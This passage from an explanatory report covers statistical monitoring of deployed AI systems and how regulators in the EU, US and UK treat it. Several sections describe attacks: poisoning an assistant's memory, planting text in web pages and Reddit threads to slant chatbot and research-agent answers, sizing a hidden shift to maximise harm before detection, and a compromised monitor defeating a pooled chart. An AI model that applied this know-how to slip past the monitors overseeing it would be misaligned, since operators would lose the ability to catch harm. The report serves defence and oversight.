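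Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred when it checked. A successful attempt would be hard to find with any chart in this report, because it changes the memory of only one user's assistant. If one user in 1,000 had a poisoned memory, the operator's averages would hardly change, but those users might get slanted recommendations for months.

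Governments may be trying something similar on a larger scale. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked unit. The documents describe creating 200,000 German web pages to influence AI systems' sources. They are evidence of intent, but they don't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

### How much harm can a hidden change do?

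Ramtin and colleagues used the formulas behind this report's earlier detection delays to study an attacker who knows the false-alarm interval, γ. If the size of the change is fixed, the delay grows like log γ, so lengthening the interval adds little delay. But the attacker can make the change smaller as γ gets larger.

If the attacker shifts the average by s standard deviations, the information per item, D, is s²/2. If s shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, D shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, so γD stays constant. The CUSUM's threshold, h, depends only on γD, so it stays constant too, and the delay grows in proportion to γ. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) prove the same kind of result for separate measurements that follow a normal or exponential distribution.

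Let the harm be the size of the shift multiplied by the delay. Combining the two formulas gives

harm = √(2γ) × (e^−h + h − 1)/√(e^h − h − 1)

The attacker's choice of s determines h. The harm is greatest when h is about 2.15, which corresponds to a shift of 3.3/√γ standard deviations. Detection then takes about 0.23γ items, and the harm is about 0.77√γ.

For the filter, γ is 100,000 labelled decisions, or 500 days' worth, and one standard deviation is 0.14. The most harmful shift is therefore about 0.15 percentage points. The table shows the delays, calculated as before, and the resulting harm if the filter makes 20,000 decisions a day.

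| Error rate rises from 2% to | Extra mistakes a day | Detection delay | Extra mistakes before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 3.6 days | 1,400 |
| 3% | 200 | 10 days | 2,000 |
| 2.5% | 100 | 27 days | 2,700 |
| 2.25% | 50 | 66 days | 3,300 |
| 2.15% | 30 | 115 days | 3,400 |
| 2.1% | 20 | 166 days | 3,300 |
| 2.05% | 10 | 265 days | 2,700 |

The attacker doesn't need to know γ precisely. Any rise between 0.05 and 0.5 points does at least three-quarters of the maximum harm.

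Deliberate attacks also make it harder to decide how many false alarms to accept. Cutting false alarms to a quarter, or one every 2,000 days, doubles the worst harm to about 6,800 mistakes. For a fixed rise to 2.5%, the same cut increases the harm by only about 40%, from 2,700 mistakes to 3,800. An operator who expects deliberate attacks should therefore accept more false alarms than one who worries only about accidents.

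Four times as many labels would halve the worst harm if false alarms stayed 500 days apart, because the attacker would have to settle for a smaller change. Detecting the worst attack would still take about 116 days.

The theory assumes independent noise in the form of Brownian motion, a constant shift, and a CUSUM designed for exactly that shift. The last assumption favours the operator, who wouldn't know which shift the attacker had chosen. For the usual chart, designed for a rise to 2.5%, the same formulas give a worst case of about 4,200 mistakes, from a rise to 2.13% that lasts 160 days. An attacker who could see the chart and adjust the attack daily might do more harm than any constant shift.

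The calculation also assumes that the attack ends at the first alarm, but staff first have to decide whether the alarm is real. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2.15% from 2% at the 5% significance level, they would need a fresh sample of about 55,000 labelled decisions, which would take nine months at 200 labels a day. Staff who checked only a few thousand decisions would probably call the alarm false, reset the chart and let the attack continue.

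### When a monitor is compromised

An operator may combine several monitors, such as separate review teams or judge models. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, worked out what happens if an attacker controls one of them. Their monitors are sensors that send measurements to a control centre, which adds them all up in one CUSUM.

Suppose three review teams share the filter's 200 daily labels equally. If all three are honest, the pooled chart gives a false alarm every 500 days and detects a rise to 2.5% in 27 days. If the filter hasn't changed but one team falsely reports an error rate of 3.5%, the average across the teams becomes 2.5%, so false alarms come every 27 days.

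To get back to one false alarm every 500 days, the operator would have to raise the chart's threshold from about 4 to 60. A real rise to 2.5% would then take at least 214 days to detect. The delay is now proportional to the false-alarm interval, γ.

To fix this, Bayraktar and Lai run a separate CUSUM for each monitor and act only when a second one raises an alarm. One compromised monitor can't cause a false alarm by itself, and it can't block a real one if at least two uncompromised monitors remain. The delay again grows only like log γ, whatever the compromised monitor reports.

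The protection makes detection slower when everyone is honest, because each chart has less data. For the three review teams, the average delay would be between 71 and 143 days if one team dishonestly stayed silent about a real rise. An operator with many monitors can recover some of the lost speed by dividing them into three groups, pooling the data within each group, and waiting for two groups to raise an alarm.

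The rule also works with several dishonest monitors, provided they are fewer than half and the operator waits for one more alarm than the largest possible number of them. But the proof assumes that the honest monitors are independent and all see the change. Three judge models from the same developer might fail together after one update. If only one team reviews messages in Portuguese and the filter gets worse in that language, a second alarm may never come.

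### Which defences help

Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that one-off certification can't limit what happens afterwards, but continued monitoring with the power to revoke approval can limit the excess harm. Continued monitoring still needs a baseline that the attacker can't change.

In the network experiments, traffic that grew by 5% a week was 16% above its pre-attack level after three weeks and would have been 63% above it after ten. A frozen reference would show this growth, most of which a moving baseline would hide, but it would also raise alarms when traffic grew for ordinary reasons.

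An AI operator can partly avoid those alarms by testing every new version on the same messages, with labels that people assigned before the attack could have started. The operator should keep the messages secret, so that an attacker can't design the poisoning to leave the test results unchanged, and shouldn't take the labels from users' spam reports, which an attacker could file. Even a secret test can miss a narrow attack. If poisoning makes a filter wrongly accept any message that contains one unusual phrase, the filter will still get a normal score on a thousand messages without that phrase.

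Data provenance, the record of where data came from, helps staff find the cause of an alarm. An operator who knows which account supplied each training label can remove the labels from one group of accounts, retrain the filter and see whether the errors disappear. The operator can also use these records to cap how much any account contributes. For an assistant with a memory, the operator can record which page or message led to each saved instruction. Microsoft's protections include separating users' instructions from outside content and letting users see and delete what its assistant has saved.

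Caps on volume work less well for systems that read the web. When Zhang and colleagues planted text in full Reddit threads, it made up only 0.5% to 4% of what the systems retrieved. The systems' reports still named the invented product in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the text reached the system. Blocking all user-written sites stops this attack but also removes useful posts. In a test on Co-STORM, blocking cut the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and lowered a quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that this score may miss much of what ordinary users' experience adds to a report.

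They also tried to filter out the planted text by measuring how predictable its wording was, since some older attacks used garbled text. But the planted text was more fluent than real posts, so a filter that removed odd wording would mostly have removed real posts.

A separate monitor can make an attack harder because the attacker has to get past two systems that work differently. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) combined a malware classifier with a drift detector that chose the 500 most unusual files for people to inspect. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the drift detector didn't select it. Adding more poisoned files to the training data sometimes lowered the attack's success rate. As the drift detector learned to distinguish the poisoned files, it placed files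 with the attacker's pattern further from ordinary harmless ones.

That protection depended on the drift detector's design. When the researchers altered malware to evade the systems without poisoning them, one type of detector flagged large alterations as unusual, but another could treat the same files as normal. The inspections would also be a lot of work for a busy filter. The 500 files were 8% to 12% of all new files in the test, and the same share of the filter's 20,000 daily decisions would be at least 1,600 reviews a day, eight times as many as in the example.

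Finally, an operator can limit how far retraining may move a system. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) studies a detector that measures each item's distance from a continually updated average. It shows that an unrestricted attacker can poison this detector effectively, but suitable outside constraints put a strict upper limit on what the attacker can gain. Tests on real web traffic supported the calculations.

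The limit on changes to a filter, like the limit on revisions to a frozen baseline, should apply to the total change since the last version people approved. If updates can together change no more than 3% of decisions on a fixed set of messages without human review, an attacker can't get further by going more slowly. But spammers' methods also change, so legitimate updates will reach the limit too, and reviewers will have to work out how much of the change came from an attacker.

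## What monitoring do regulators require, and what is done in practice?

The main EU, US and UK rules on AI monitoring don't set a false-alarm rate, a maximum detection delay or a minimum sample size. The EU has also postponed its broadest monitoring duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The best evidence about actual practice comes from medicine, where approval documents and published studies seldom describe any ongoing monitoring.

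### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main monitoring duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to follow it. The provider chooses what to measure, the baseline to compare it with and the limit that triggers an alarm.

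Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and two after a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The period starts when the provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident, so a provider could still meet the deadline if a hiring tool began to discriminate in January and nobody noticed until November.

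Articles 72 and 73 appear to have no practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It doesn't change the general start date of 2 August 2026, which covers both articles, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet.

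Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Act leaves open the details of how to monitor a system, so those standards could still specify them.

The Act will cover a high-risk system launched before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a hiring tool in 2026, leave its design unchanged, and never come under Article 72, even if the tool got worse every year as the applicants changed. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an update was significant, because providers disclose little about them.

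### Filters, recommenders and answer engines

Most AI intermediaries aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

| Intermediary | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners for jobs, credit or public benefits | Yes, from December 2027 | Generally none |
| Content filters on online platforms | Generally no | Yes, most of them for very large platforms |
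| Spam filters for private email | No | No platform duties |
| Recommenders | Generally no | Yes, most of them for very large platforms |
| News summarisers and answer engines | Generally no | Mainly if they are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine |

The list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Because this depends on intended purpose, a news summariser that gradually became slanted would normally fall outside the list, even if it affected votes. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, but a slight slant would probably not qualify as one.

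The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring the records a control chart needs. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their recommenders and moderation systems create, including risks to elections and fundamental rights. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Every six months, platforms of this size must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, separately for each official EU language.

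The TikTok and YouTube accuracy figures in the first section come from reports of this kind, and YouTube's are an example of how little overall accuracy can show. Half-yearly averages also reveal changes late and in little detail. If accuracy fell from 98% to 97% halfway through a period, the platform would report 97.5%, and readers couldn't tell whether the fall was sudden or gradual.

The AI Act amendment gives the European Commission supervisory powers over AI systems that are very large platforms or search engines, or are part of one. The Commission could therefore supervise a large answer engine under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The amendment strengthens enforcement of existing duties but doesn't create a statistical standard.

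### Medical devices and NIST guidance

In the US, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days of learning about them. This duty works poorly for slow drift. Suppose a model that looks for cancer in X-rays used to catch 90% of cases and now catches 85%. Among 250 patients with cancer, it misses about 37 instead of 25. Each additional miss looks like the misses doctors already expected, so the additional misses may never be reported as malfunctions.

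Many health applications aren't medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of AI in health care.

A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which sets out future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans (Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The plans cover deliberate changes to the device, so even a good one wouldn't by itself catch drift caused by new patients or equipment.

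The FDA is still working out how to monitor the performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme that is developing ways to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and find the causes of a decline in performance. On 30 September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how to measure these devices in real use, including how to detect and reduce performance changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

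Great Britain's medical device rules, in force since June 2025, require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning about them. Manufacturers must also report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, and EU device law imposes a similar duty. This trend reporting resembles a control chart, but the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and the count includes only incidents that someone noticed.

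The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has documented the difficulties of monitoring but has not set requirements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, baselines and correct labels, and often didn't know what to do after detecting an anomaly. They also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. A separate White House memorandum requires federal agencies to monitor some of their AI systems.

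| Rule or guidance | In effect in December 2026? | What the operator must measure or report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | No practical effect before December 2027 | Performance, by measures the provider chooses | None for detection |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No practical effect before December 2027 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after learning of one |
| Digital Services Act, very large platforms | Yes | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | A report every six months |
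| US device rules | Yes | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Normally 30 days after learning of one |
| British device rules | Yes | Serious incidents, and significant increases in others | 2 to 15 days after learning of a serious incident |
| NIST report | Not binding | Nothing | None |

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the project at a conference in November. ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help it build a framework for measuring devices over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Schabacker didn't give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

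According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil calls this a nationwide surveillance system, which sounds more ambitious than the framework Schabacker described. If ECRI collects the data only after recruitment ends, it won't have a full year of results before spring 2028.

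Pooling data from several hospitals could make a decline in performance much easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 85% in the cancer example, at the 5% significance level, ECRI would need about 250 patients with cancer, or about 50,000 examinations if five in every 1,000 people screened have cancer. But pooled results can hide a local fault, such as the X-ray software update described in the first section, so ECRI would also need to examine each hospital's results separately.

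ECRI has also extended its voluntary reporting network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The reports may reveal faults that no chart was designed to find. But as with voluntary vaccine reports, ECRI can't tell from these reports how common a fault is unless it also knows how often hospitals use each device.

The number of AI medical devices to monitor is growing quickly. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* gives about 1,450 for the end of 2025, and Yesil gives more than 1,600 for December 2026. The first two totals probably reflect different ways of counting, since a few weeks' growth is unlikely to explain the gap.

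### How much monitoring happens in practice?

The most widely quoted figure is that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure from a 2024 review of gaps in what manufacturers report. The true share could be higher because some manufacturers may have plans they don't publish, but having a plan doesn't mean a manufacturer carries it out.

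A more recent review, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), covered 12 studies of AI systems in clinical use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a study may not mention oversight that exists. The sample is also small, so even if the 12 were a random sample of all deployments, finding none would be consistent with up to 22% having such oversight.

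Many devices also lack good evidence for setting a baseline. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and found only three with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, though the search may have missed unregistered studies. If nobody measured a device's effect on patients at launch, a hospital can't later tell whether that effect has worsened.

Even when a clinician checks every result, the hospital may not know how well the checks work. Schabacker gave the example of a doctor who glances at an X-ray that an AI system has already interpreted. The hospital can record that the doctor looked at the image, but it would have to test separately how many serious errors the doctor would catch.

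### The case for a statistical standard

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinical AI needs monitoring with known error rates. They note that FDA guidance encourages "statistically valid" monitoring, but that clinicians often rely on occasional manual checks of average performance. Patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

Their proposal treats monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator first tests whether the data have changed since launch. If they have, the operator tests whether performance, M, has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ:

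M(at launch) − M(now) > τ

A separate test checks whether performance is below a fixed minimum. If performance has declined, the operator looks for the groups most affected and collects labels from them to recalibrate the model.

The choice of τ can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose the filter's operator compares a sample from launch with an equally large recent sample, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5% at the 5% significance level. Each sample needs about 10,900 labels if τ = 0, and about 43,500 if τ = 0.25 percentage points. At 200 labels a day, labelling a sample of 43,500 would take seven months.

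Dolin and colleagues prefer these tests to a model that keeps learning after release, because continual updates need frequent labels and make it harder to tell which version caused a fault. They also reject conformal methods, partly because hospital data often break the exchangeability assumption described earlier. The same objection applies to their own proposal, which assumes that items within each period are independent and come from the same distribution. Within a period, this is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, though it allows the distribution to differ between periods.

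Repeating these tests every day would also cause the false-alarm problem described earlier. Dolin and colleagues recommend sequential methods for running many monitors at once, but they leave detecting gradual decline as an open problem. Their framework covers models that make predictions, so it would suit a filter or a screener better than a chatbot.

The general argument doesn't depend on these particular tests. A provider could use a CUSUM or an e-detector instead and still state the test's false-alarm interval, expected delay and number of labels. A regulator could then compare two providers' claims, which it can't do if both only promise to monitor performance.

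### The cost of labels and alarms

The strongest practical objection is the cost of labels, which depends heavily on how small a change the law requires operators to detect. The table applies the earlier delay formulas to the filter example, assuming a rule that requires detection within 30 days on average, with one false alarm every 500 days.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Labels needed per day | Cost per year at $1 a label |
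|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13 | $5,000 |
| 3% | 46 | $17,000 |
| 2.5% | 170 | $62,000 |
| 2.25% | 660 | $240,000 |

The $1 price is invented, and a specialist's reading of an X-ray would cost much more. A filter needs the same number of labels however much traffic it handles, so the cost falls most heavily on small companies. ArentFox Schiff raises this concern about medical AI, arguing that surveillance costs could keep new companies out of the market. Monitoring all 24 official EU languages separately would multiply the cost by 24.

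Hospitals worry about who would do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and developers, and for help with the infrastructure that monitoring needs. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, also wants manufacturers to be accountable, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). But hospitals usually hold the records of patient outcomes, so manufacturers can't do the monitoring alone.

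More monitoring also means more false alarms. A hospital that charts four patient groups separately for each of 20 AI tools has 80 charts. If each chart produced one false alarm every 500 days, staff would have to investigate one about every six days and might begin to ignore them. If each produced one only every 5,000 days, staff would face one about every two months. By the earlier calculations, this change would less than double the filter's detection delay, which may be acceptable if staff then take the alarms seriously.

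### Privacy, paperwork and targeted rules

Monitoring for hidden bias may require sensitive information, such as ethnicity or political opinions. Rao and colleagues cite concerns that activity logs contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent. The AI Act amendment removes part of this obstacle by letting providers and deployers of AI systems outside the high-risk list use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. It doesn't require them to do so, and they may still have to persuade people to provide the data.

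Industry groups have asked the FDA to rely on existing controls. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the Health Innovation Alliance, which accepts mandatory studies for high-risk devices but wants lighter oversight for others. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes concentrating AI-specific surveillance on devices with unpredictable outputs that could seriously harm patients. This would save money, but it could miss some drift if regulators judged predictability from the model alone. For example, the breast-screening model in the first section went wrong because the X-ray equipment changed.

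A legal duty to monitor can also lead companies to produce paperwork rather than monitor effectively. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring, and another complained of waiting months for permission to run low-risk field studies. Others raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target. A platform could satisfy a vague duty by reporting consistently high overall accuracy while still missing most of the harm.

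Regulators could make this harder by testing the monitor itself. For example, an inspector could add known errors to the filter's sample until its error rate reached 3%, then measure how long the operator took to raise an alarm. The test should also cover what staff do next. According to Health Data Management, a hospital needs to decide in advance who can override an AI device, suspend it across a unit, and declare it safe to use again.
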